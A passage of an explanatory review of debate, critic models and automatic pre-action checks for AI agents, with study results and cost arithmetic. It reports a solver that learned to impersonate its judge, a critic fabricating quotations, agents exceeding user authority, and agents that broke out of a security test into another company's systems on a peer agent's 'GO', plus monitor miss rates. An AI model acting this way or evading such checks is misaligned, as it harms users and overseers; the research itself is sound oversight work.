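A self-rebuttal check has the same form, since a plan should pass only if it survives every objection. But the formula assumes the critic finds the best objection, and a real critic tries only a few. Longer debates let the same judge settle harder questions. With perfect debaters, a judge capable only of quick checks can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

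Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two programs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing single pixels to a simple classifier. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels. The programs could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them. A debate about deleting the table invoices_old needs a similar guarantee, for instance that the judge can open any log a debater quotes. The researchers also point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody reveals the result.

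Debate was intended mainly for training. A model that expects an opponent to expose its lies should learn not to tell them, and after training it can answer without a debate. A self-rebuttal check takes place just before an action, so it depends much more on the quality of each objection.

### Arguments too large to check

The original theory assumed that the honest debater could do an exponential amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that the honest side can win with a polynomial amount, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. This requires the debaters to write out their whole argument in a form that a person could check.

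Shorter debates are vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know there is a mistake but neither can find it. Suppose a model claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows the claim is false. The model then divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. One of those claims must be wrong, but the opponent would have to factor the number to show which one, and RSA encryption relies on that being impractical. An agent could hide a mistake in a long script in much the same way, without knowing where the mistake is.

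*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate between two models. The prover breaks its argument into subclaims, and the estimator, acting as critic, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw in the argument. The prover earns a reward if it can identify which probability is wrong and in which direction, but if it can't locate its own mistake, it can do little better than guess. The estimator needs somewhat more computation than the prover, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level.

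An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong. For example, an argument that most studies support a drug is 4-stable if two thirds of them do, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared.

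If a conclusion needs all of its subclaims, ρ equals the number of subclaims. The case for deleting invoices_old might need four: no scheduled job reads the table, no person needs it, no law requires the company to keep it, and the backup works. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the plan's chance of being wrong could be as high as 20%.

This kind of debate rejects a claim when the prover has no stable argument for it, so it guards against bad plans but also rejects some good ones. The guarantee is mathematical and assumes the human judge's answers are correct. In July 2026, the researchers corrected an error in their original definition of stability. Still, the result suggests that the critic in a self-rebuttal check should be able to stop an action by showing that too much of the case for it is unverified, even if the critic cannot say what will go wrong.

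### Debates with and without hidden information

In the best-known early success, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue over a question about a story that the judge had not read. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for language-model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. The debaters could quote the story, so the judges gained facts as well as arguments. A study led by Zachary Kenton later that year included maths, coding and logic problems in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On those problems, the benefit was smaller, and debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

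A critic that reads the same 90-day log as the judge is in the position of Kenton's debaters, with nothing to add except argument.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when argument alone helps a weaker judge. A model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a separate run of the same model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the first model defends its solution and nobody criticises it, and scored the judges on how well they identified both right and wrong solutions.

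| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score (points) | Judge did its own checking, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
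| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairs. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. These judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and a simpler prompt halved the gain for the largest Qwen model. Before relying on a critic, a company could test on its own tasks whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

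Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they also read the rebuttals. The answer step of a self-rebuttal check may therefore add little when the agent only argues. It is more likely to help if the agent looks something up, which these models could not do.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates on people who often started out wrong. Their human experiments involved 507 decisions about little-known scientific and technological subjects. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Questioning a single adviser did not raise accuracy.

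The results for language models as judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance. So adding a critic may do harm.

Human judges also respond to how an argument sounds. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and pick the culprit. In some debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it accused the right person (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six language models, so typical jargon may have less effect.

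### Critics that learn to find flaws

One way to train a critic is to plant mistakes for it to find. At OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues (2024) paid people to insert bugs into code written by a model and describe them, which gave the critic examples of good criticism. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

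Critics without special training may invent few flaws. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions rather than inventing objections, especially on the logic puzzles.

Another approach changes the critic's reward. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains a critic that sees several models' answers to a question, then gives its own. The reward compares the critic's accuracy with the models' average, so it is highest when the critic is right and they are wrong. Rewarding a critic this way encourages it to look for mistakes that the agent would overlook.

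In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic together on maths problems. Both were the same Gemini model, but they had different prompts and could not see each other's private reasoning. A weaker model voted eight times on whether the solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

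When the researchers trained the solver without a critic, it learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near the peak for much longer. The solver reached 77.3% when trained on the correct answers, which gives a rough upper limit.

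The critic learned to point out skipped steps, but also to quibble about ambiguous wording. By the end of training, it rarely conceded, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long criticisms. When the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning at length, the critic began to fabricate quotations from the problem, and the judge often believed them. In that setting, letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate. A reply can therefore help when the judge is weak and the critic may be dishonest, even though Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from it with their critics.

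### Discussion, voting and CourtGuard

Researchers also use "debate" to mean multi-agent discussion, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The goal is usually agreement, and no model is assigned to attack an answer. To find out whether discussion is worth the extra computation, researchers need to compare it with asking the same models separately and taking a vote. Choi, Zhu and Li did this on seven benchmarks in *Debate or Vote* (2025) and found that voting accounted for most of the improvement.

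Carro and colleagues also found little benefit from discussion when they formed panels of judges. People who had read a debate were right 63.0% of the time before talking it over with others and 62.2% afterwards. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Models often gave up a correct minority view, as students did in the airline experiment.

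Cooperation between models may still suit weak judges better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step before the judge decided. This method beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but was 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate for two stronger groups. A weak judge may find an agreed chain of steps easier to check than two sophisticated arguments.

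Discussion can also make models' answers safer. In *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025), models discussed requests designed to draw out harmful answers, which reduced unsafe responses by up to 17.7%. The models often failed to criticise one another unless prompted, so the researchers tried adding either a "devil" that rejects every answer and an "angel" that supports it, or a questioner that asks for evidence. They also kept the final evaluator separate from the debaters, because models that share a mistaken belief may be unable to correct each other.

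*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) assigns the roles more formally. To decide whether a language model's response is safe, the system first retrieves the relevant passages of a written policy. An attacker then argues that the response breaks the policy or could lead to real harm, and a defender points to exemptions or practical obstacles. After two rounds, a judge rates the policy threat and the practical threat from 1 to 3 each and adds the ratings. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

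Their results include simpler methods that use the same models. The figures are average accuracies across eight sets of test cases.

| Method | Llama-3-70B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| One judge with a simple prompt | 63% | 83% |
| One judge with a prompt to reason | 86% | 85% |
| Several agents voting | 86% | 86% |
| CourtGuard, two rounds | 86% | 87% |

For Llama, the attacker and defender did no better than one judge with a good prompt. CourtGuard's clearer advantage is that users can change the policy without retraining. With Wikipedia's rules as the policy, the system identified vandalism with 90% accuracy in a sample of 100 edits. In the invoices_old case, the attacker could read the company's rules on keeping records, which the agent may never have opened.

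However, the scoring would need to change for a self-rebuttal check. A plan that clearly breaks record-keeping rules (3) but looks harmless in practice (1) scores 4 in total, so the judge would call it borderline even though the objection about records is still valid.

### How separate the critic needs to be

A model that writes an objection and its answer in the same response loses nothing if the objection fails. In the debate that Kenton and colleagues trained, the critic received a higher reward for winning, so it was trying to make its objections succeed. This gives its failed objections some value as evidence. The critic had the same weights as the solver, so this advantage came from its opposing goal and separate reasoning.

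A debater's opinion of its own performance is a poor substitute for a judge's. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Prasad and Nguyen asked the LLMs on both sides to estimate their chances of winning. The average estimate rose from 73% at the start to 83% by the final round, although the two sides' chances cannot total more than 100%. An agent that reports having defeated every objection to its own action may be just as overconfident.

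Supporters of self-rebuttal can reply that a fresh copy of the agent, without the planning history, is separate enough. Good evidence supports this. The successful critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues were fresh runs of the model that had written the solution. *Self-Correction Bench* showed that models correct a mistake more readily when it appears in somebody else's text than in their own. A company can also add a fresh copy without buying another model.

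But the copy can inherit the agent's mistake through its instructions. Carro and colleagues put a false belief about the subject into the instructions of some judges. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right answer only 13.1% of the time before reading a debate and 8.1% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. These models were judges, so a critic might behave differently. But a request to "review the deletion of an unused table" already contains the agent's mistaken belief that the table is unused. It is safer to give the copy the engineer's original request, the exact command and access to the records, and let it check whether anybody uses the table.

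A different model may not share the false assumptions that a fresh copy of the agent inherits from training. Carro and colleagues found that discussion improved the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the members came from several model families. The accuracy of panels of seven identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had different personas, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference.

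A critic from another company can still make the same errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on maths problems with itself as the judge. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also wrongly accepted these answers. After the first round of training, judges from three families all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted. A developer who trains an agent to pass its self-rebuttal check could have the same problem, even with a critic from another company.

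A fresh copy of the agent's model is a sensible minimum for a separate critic, and a different model is worth the extra cost when a mistake would be serious. Neither can make up for records it can't access.

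## Checks before action in tested and deployed agents

Most experiments on self-critique and debate ended with an answer, and a wrong answer had no consequences. Researchers have also tested checks on agents that were about to act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have built automatic checks into their coding agents. These checks differ in what the critic can look up and in what the agent may do after an objection.

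### Preparing an alternative

*Devil's Advocate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the idea, in which an agent suggested an alternative to each action before taking it. The agent used GPT-4 and attempted 812 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. To get the alternative, the software asked the agent to continue the sentence "If your answer above is not correct, instead, the next action should be:". The agent still tried its first choice, and if the result didn't fit its plan, it went back and tried the alternative.

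For example, the agent might have to find the colour of a picture frame that a customer bought in November 2022. The account shows three orders from that month, so the agent opens one, keeps the other two as alternatives, and returns to the list if the first contains no picture frame.

After seven rounds, the agent had completed 23.5% of the tasks. A simpler agent that planned and acted without preparing alternatives completed 19.8%, and an agent that searched through several possible actions at each step completed 22.7%. Wang and colleagues did not test their agent without the question about alternatives, so the question's effect can't be isolated. The closest comparison is the search agent, which also had alternatives to fall back on, but the two differ by only six or seven tasks out of 812, which could easily be chance. The question may have made the agent more persistent, since it started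 a new plan 0.64 times per task, compared with 1.16 for the search agent.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its agent was far weaker than current ones and was asked for a different action, not for a reason to hold back. The method also relies on being able to undo a mistake by returning to the previous page. An agent that deletes the table invoices_old and then finds out about the auditors can't undo the deletion that way.

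### A critic that must approve every action

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) came closer to a full self-rebuttal check. The agents solved planning problems, such as moving parcels between cities or assigning traffic to servers. Each action had requirements, such as a server having room for more traffic, and an action that broke one ended the task in failure. In one version, a separate call to the same model reviewed every proposed action and could reject it with a reason. This critic saw everything the agent had seen but could not look anything up.

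The critic made almost no difference to invalid actions, which ended 67% of 160 attempts without it and 66% with it. The share of attempts that ran out of steps rose from 0.6% to 15.0%, because every rejected proposal used up a step. Agents with the critic also used 1.8 times as many tokens, the word fragments by which companies measure and charge for a model's work. None of the four models completed more tasks with the critic. On problems that had no solution, agents recognised this in 5 of 40 attempts without the critic and in none with it.

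An experiment of this size could have missed an improvement of several percentage points. The models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which do not reason at length before answering, so a newer model might make a better critic. The agents also had a simple remedy, which was to request the current state of the problem, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions even though they could at any time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that the model should not decide whether to check, and that other software should intercept invalid actions. For invoices_old, this would mean that software searches the company's scheduled jobs before every deletion, even if neither the agent nor its critic requests it.

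### Predicting what an action will do

An agent could also test its plan by imagining the result. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, studied this in a text game about household chores, where a planning program could work out the best move at every step. The agent chose between several actions after reading a note about each. The researchers varied the notes and kept everything else the same. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B:

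| Note about each possible action | Best move chosen at a single step | Games completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| The agent's own prediction of the result | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| A reminder of what the agent had seen earlier | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| The agent's prediction for a different action | 78.2% | 76.1% |
| The true result | 93.8% | 88.8% |

At a single step, the agent's predictions did not help, although the notes clearly affected its choices, since true notes improved them and mismatched notes made them worse. Two other models showed the same pattern. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, predicted success for 86% of the actions that were impossible. Predictions from the stronger Qwen model improved Llama's choices by 5.0 percentage points, while Llama's predictions worsened Qwen's choices by 3.3 points. This agrees with the debate experiments, in which a critic helped only if it was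 better than the judge.

Over a whole game, however, the agent's own predictions helped as much as the truth. Chen and Chen attribute this to the notes reminding the agent of information it already had but would otherwise have had to find in a long history. A reminder that predicted nothing gave two thirds of the benefit. The predictions were mostly wrong. When the agent followed a prediction about where an object would be, the object was there 32% of the time.

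Writing objections may help an agent in the same way. After hours of work, an agent may no longer be considering that its log goes back only 90 days, and writing an objection could remind it just before it deletes the table. The agent could not raise an objection about the auditors, because it has never come across them. The evidence comes from one simple game with fixed rules, so the size of the benefit may differ in a company's systems.

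### Specific questions instead of open argument

The strongest results for a check before action come from *Think Before You Act*, which tests a gate called JevAct on customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated phone company. Another model plays the customer. The gate checks every command that changes a record, such as one that cancels a booking. For the phone company, it also checks hand-offs, in which the agent transfers the customer to a person or says that nothing more can be done.

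Before the agents start work, Claude Opus 4.6 turns the company's policy into code checks and questions for a separate model. For an airline, the code might check whether a customer booked within the last 24 hours, and the separate model might check whether the customer asked to cancel or only enquired about cancelling. A rule then combines the answers, because the airline allows a cancellation for any one of several reasons.

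When the gate flags a command, the agent learns what the problem is. It can correct the command, ask the customer for missing information or explain why it can't help. It may also submit the same command again if it thinks the gate is wrong. A second flag instructs the agent to reply to the customer instead, but the gate does not check a third attempt.

The instructions for writing the hand-off checks contain a rule that would suit a self-rebuttal check: "A condition that was never discussed is NOT ruled out". Without this rule, the gate treated a step that applies only to customers abroad as settled, although nobody had asked whether the customer was travelling. An agent makes the same mistake if it rules out yearly use of invoices_old because nobody has mentioned it.

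All eight agents improved on the phone company's tasks. The share of tasks they completed in all three runs rose by 16.9 percentage points on average, and from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the airline's tasks, the same measure rose for four of six agents and fell for two. A likely reason for the difference is that the phone company's agents often gave up too early, which the hand-off check can prevent. If so, much of the gain came from keeping agents working rather than from stopping harmful actions. The gain also depended on which model simulated the customer. With a different model, the change on the phone company's tasks was −1.8 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

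A smaller test with GPT-4.1 on the airline's 50 tasks suggests which parts of the gate matter:

| Version of the gate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Every change flagged once, without checking it | 50.0% |
| Questions only | 57.1% |
| Code checks only | 68.0% |
| Questions and code, one revision allowed | 68.0% |
| Questions and code, two revisions allowed | 72.0% |

Each version ran only once, and a single task accounts for two percentage points, so the differences between the best three mean little. Code that read the records seems to have helped more than a model's judgement of the conversation. Simply being asked to think again did not help GPT-4.1, but it did help the agent gpt-oss-120b. Flagging each of that agent's changes once, or flagging changes at random, raised its success in all three runs from 32% to 42%, as much as the full gate did. An agent's improvement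 after an objection is therefore weak evidence that the objection was correct.

The gate's questions also missed most errors. The researchers collected 260 changes that airline agents had proposed, of which 101 were wrong. The separate model's answers flagged 32 of the wrong changes and only 2 of the 159 right ones. In 42 of the wrong changes, the agent had misunderstood what the customer wanted, which the questions could not catch because they covered only the company's policy. This is the strongest reason for open argument, although nobody has shown that a critic free to raise any objection would find those 42 errors.

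Checking with fixed questions adds little to the cost of running an agent. On the phone company's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 read 17% more tokens with the gate than without it, and the separate model read about 12,700 additional tokens per task. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 needed fewer corrections and read only 3% more tokens with the gate. On the airline's tasks, the separate model cost less than a fifth of a cent per task. GPT-4.1 cost about two cents per task in the same role and did not produce better results.

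### The same command for different reasons

Whether a command is acceptable can depend on who asked for it. *Same Action, Different Justification* (2026) introduces a test made of matched pairs of cases. In each pair, an agent issues the same irreversible command twice, but only one command came from a genuine request. In the database example, the engineer might have asked the agent to delete invoices_old, or the agent might have read the suggestion in an old file.

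Filters that look for dangerous words separated none of the pairs. A model that saw the user's input and the command separated the pairs in two of five groups, the two in which the user's intention was visible. Three stronger models also failed on one of the other three groups, which suggests that the first model lacked information rather than intelligence. A program that traced the steps from the command back to the request separated the pairs in all five groups.

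The program's perfect score may not carry over to real systems, because the same paper introduces both the program and the test. A genuine request can also be a mistake. If the engineer had asked for the deletion without knowing about the auditors, the chain would be intact and the company would still lose the table. But in the original example, the engineer asked only for disk space, so the missing link would give the judge a reason to stop the agent even if no critic thought of the auditors.

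### Approval by habit

Until 2026, the main safeguard in coding agents was to ask the user before running a risky command, but people quickly get used to such requests. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, those who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% after 50 or more ordinary requests. Claude Code's automatic check, auto mode, stopped 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 that testers had approved and missed only 6 that testers had caught.

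Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of the company's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes.

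Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This only weakly supports the experiment's result, because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

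### How often automatic approval fails

Auto mode works in two stages. A fast filter first allows or blocks each command without reasoning, and errs on the side of blocking. If it blocks a command, the same model reconsiders it, this time reasoning at length. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted.

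OpenAI's Codex has a similar system called Auto-review. The agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files and edit those in the project. A second agent decides whether to allow actions outside the sandbox. The table shows the published rates for both systems.

| System and test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 17% | 0.4% |
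| Claude Code, commands shown to paid testers | 11% | not measured |
| Codex, artificial cases of agents going too far | 9.7% | 0.9% |

In Claude Code's two-stage check, reasoning at length removed almost all the false alarms but made misses more than twice as common. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The sample had only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Still, the pattern suggests that an agent arguing against its own action could raise the right objection and then accept a bad answer to it.

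Anthropic also tried letting the judge read the agent's messages and tool output, and the judge did worse. The company thinks a shorter record is easier to read and makes the judge less likely to be influenced by the agent's own view of the situation. The experiment added both kinds of information at once, so it doesn't show how much harm the agent's arguments did. Codex's reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and tool output but not its hidden reasoning. The two companies used different test cases, so comparing their miss rates doesn't show which design is better.

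Codex's false alarm rate is the share of requests that users had approved and the reviewer rejected. If users approve by habit, some of those rejections may have been correct.

An independent test gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in 128 scenarios that varied in how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). Some actions never reached the judge because Claude Code doesn't review edits to files inside the project, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among the types of action that the judge does review. A stress test concentrates on difficult cases, so these rates are weak evidence of how auto mode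 performs in ordinary use. They do show that a miss rate of 17% depends heavily on which actions the developer chose to test.

Anthropic has improved auto mode since that test, mainly by giving the judge more information, such as whether a code repository is public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved work. On artificial attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

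### Whether an objection was available

A self-rebuttal check might have prevented some published accidents. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent deleted the branches on the remote server that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A critic could have raised this possibility from the wording of the request alone, and the agent could have settled it by asking the user one question.

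In the PocketOS accident, the agent could also have objected that it had not checked which database its newly found key gave access to. Both objections concern something the agent had not verified, and unlike the objection about the auditors, neither requires knowledge that only someone else had. Self-rebuttal seems most promising for accidents like these, although hindsight makes it easy to overestimate the chance that an agent would have raised the right objection.

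Sometimes an agent objects to an action and takes it anyway. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One agent reasoned, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Then another agent wrote "GO" on a message board that the agents had improvised, and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent's objection was sound, but it treated this message as authorisation, which the other agent had no authority to give, and ran the code.

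The researchers' own experiments suggest that this gap between judging and acting is common. They gave six recent models tasks such as choosing a genuine offer from online listings that included a scam, while another model gave advice. Malicious advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average. Yet when asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, the models gave harmful advice negative ratings on average and helpful advice positive ones.

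Robinson and colleagues then made the agents' choices depend on these ratings. With malicious advice, the agents now performed about as well as they did with no advice, and they kept most of the benefit of good advice. The study used only 24 tasks, and the errors came from an adviser rather than the agents' own plans. Even so, the result supports making a check binding, because an agent that only has to write down its doubts may ignore them, while a rule can stop it from acting until somebody resolves them.

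### Objections without a right of reply

In Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a separate model reviews the agent's action, and the agent cannot overturn a refusal by replying to it. Neither company describes requiring the agent to argue against its own action. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for Codex, explains that after a refusal the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and must find a safer way to reach the goal or ask the user. It may not pursue the same result by a workaround, and three refusals in a row end its turn. The user can approve a refused action for one more try, but the reviewer checks it again and can refuse it again.

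According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI separates the roles of agent and reviewer because an agent trying to finish a task may treat approval as another obstacle. Not letting the agent reply to the reviewer seems to cause few problems in ordinary use. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped and asked in the other 3.

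However, this arrangement depends on the reviewer being right, or on a person being available when it is wrong. If the reviewer stopped the agent from deleting a table that really was unused, the agent might have conclusive evidence, such as confirmation from the finance department. Codex's reviewer could see that evidence in the tool output if the agent made a new request, but Claude Code's judge could see it only if the user repeated it. A self-rebuttal check would let the agent present the evidence directly.

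Both companies warn against relying on these systems alone, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Neither has published a miss rate for an agent that must argue against its own plan, so the benefit of adding that requirement to an existing reviewer is unknown. Researchers could start by asking agents to object to the 42 wrong changes that JevAct's questions could not detect and to an equal number of correct ones, then count how often the objections distinguish wrong changes from correct ones.

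## What a passed check is worth and what it costs

Without published error rates for self-rebuttal, any estimate of the check's value must use assumed ones. All the numbers in the following example are invented. A company's agents propose 1,000 consequential actions, 50 of which would do harm. A self-rebuttal check stops 40% of the harmful actions and 10% of the good ones.

### One thousand plans

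The check stops 20 harmful plans and 95 good ones. The other 885 plans pass, and 30 of them are harmful, so the harmful share falls from 5% to 3.4%. A pass is therefore some evidence that a plan is safe, but not much. Most of the stopped plans, 95 of 115, are good, because there were far more good plans than harmful ones to begin with.

A second check with the same error rates catches 12 of the remaining 30 harmful plans if its mistakes are independent of the first check's, and the harmful share falls to 2.3%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it catches nothing new and the share stays at 3.4%.

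Real checks fall somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models err together when judging which of two responses is better. They convert the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges built from small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. If the errors of two checks in the invented example had a correlation of 0.56, on both harmful and good plans, the second check would catch about 5 of the 30 remaining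 harmful plans instead of 12, and the harmful share would fall to 2.9%.

Using a model from another company for the second check may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's models (0.40). Errors overlapped least between leading models and small open-weight ones (0.07). Small models make more mistakes, though, and a panel that mixed both kinds was right slightly less often (91.5%) than the three best models on their own (93.3%).

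For *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by fresh copies of the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of the errors. When another company's model did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7%. That was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. In earlier work, Song found that repeated rounds of review by one model raised false alarms by 62% without finding more errors.

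### When the check pays for itself

Whether the check is worth having depends on three quantities. Let H be the harm avoided each time the check stops a harmful plan, B the cost of stopping a good plan, and c the cost of running one check. In the example, the benefit is 20H and the cost is 95B + 1,000c. Dividing both by 20 gives the break-even point:

H > 4.75B + 50c

If a false alarm takes $10 worth of an engineer's time and a check costs 52 cents, the check is worth running when stopping a harmful plan saves more than $73.50 on average. Deleting invoices_old could destroy weeks of the company's work, a loss far above that threshold. A bad edit to a file that version control can restore in a minute would fall well below it.

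The check suits irreversible actions that agents rarely take, because irreversibility makes H in the formula large and rarity limits the total number of checks and false alarms. It is harder to justify when few of the plans are harmful, as when a company sends every file edit through it. If only 5 of the 1,000 plans were harmful, the check would stop 2 of them and about 100 good ones, and H would have to exceed roughly 50B + 500c for the check to be worthwhile.

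A second check is also harder to justify than the first, because fewer harmful plans are left to find. Even if it is fully independent, it takes 885 more checks to stop 12 harmful plans, and it also stops about 86 good ones, so it is worth adding only when H exceeds about 7.1B + 74c.

The same calculation works with the error rates of existing checks on coding agents. Two rows use Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, and the last uses figures from the stress test by Ji and colleagues. Every row assumes that 50 of 1,000 plans are harmful.

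| Check | Harmful plans stopped | Good plans stopped | Harmful share of plans that pass | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 20 | 95 | 3.4% | 4.75B + 50c |
| Claude Code, fast filter alone | 47 | 81 | 0.4% | 1.7B + 21c |
| Claude Code, both stages | 42 | 4 | 0.9% | 0.1B + 24c |
| Claude Code, stress test | 10 | 188 | 5.0% | 20B + 105c |

In the stress test, Claude Code stopped harmful and acceptable actions at almost the same rate, so a pass was almost no evidence of safety. Blocking a fifth of all actions at random would have worked about as well. In Anthropic's own test, the fast filter alone would stop about 5 more harmful plans than the full system but raise 77 more false alarms. Using the filter alone is better if one harmful action does more damage than about 15 false alarms, which is plausible for a live database and unlikely for most other work.

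### A limit on filtering

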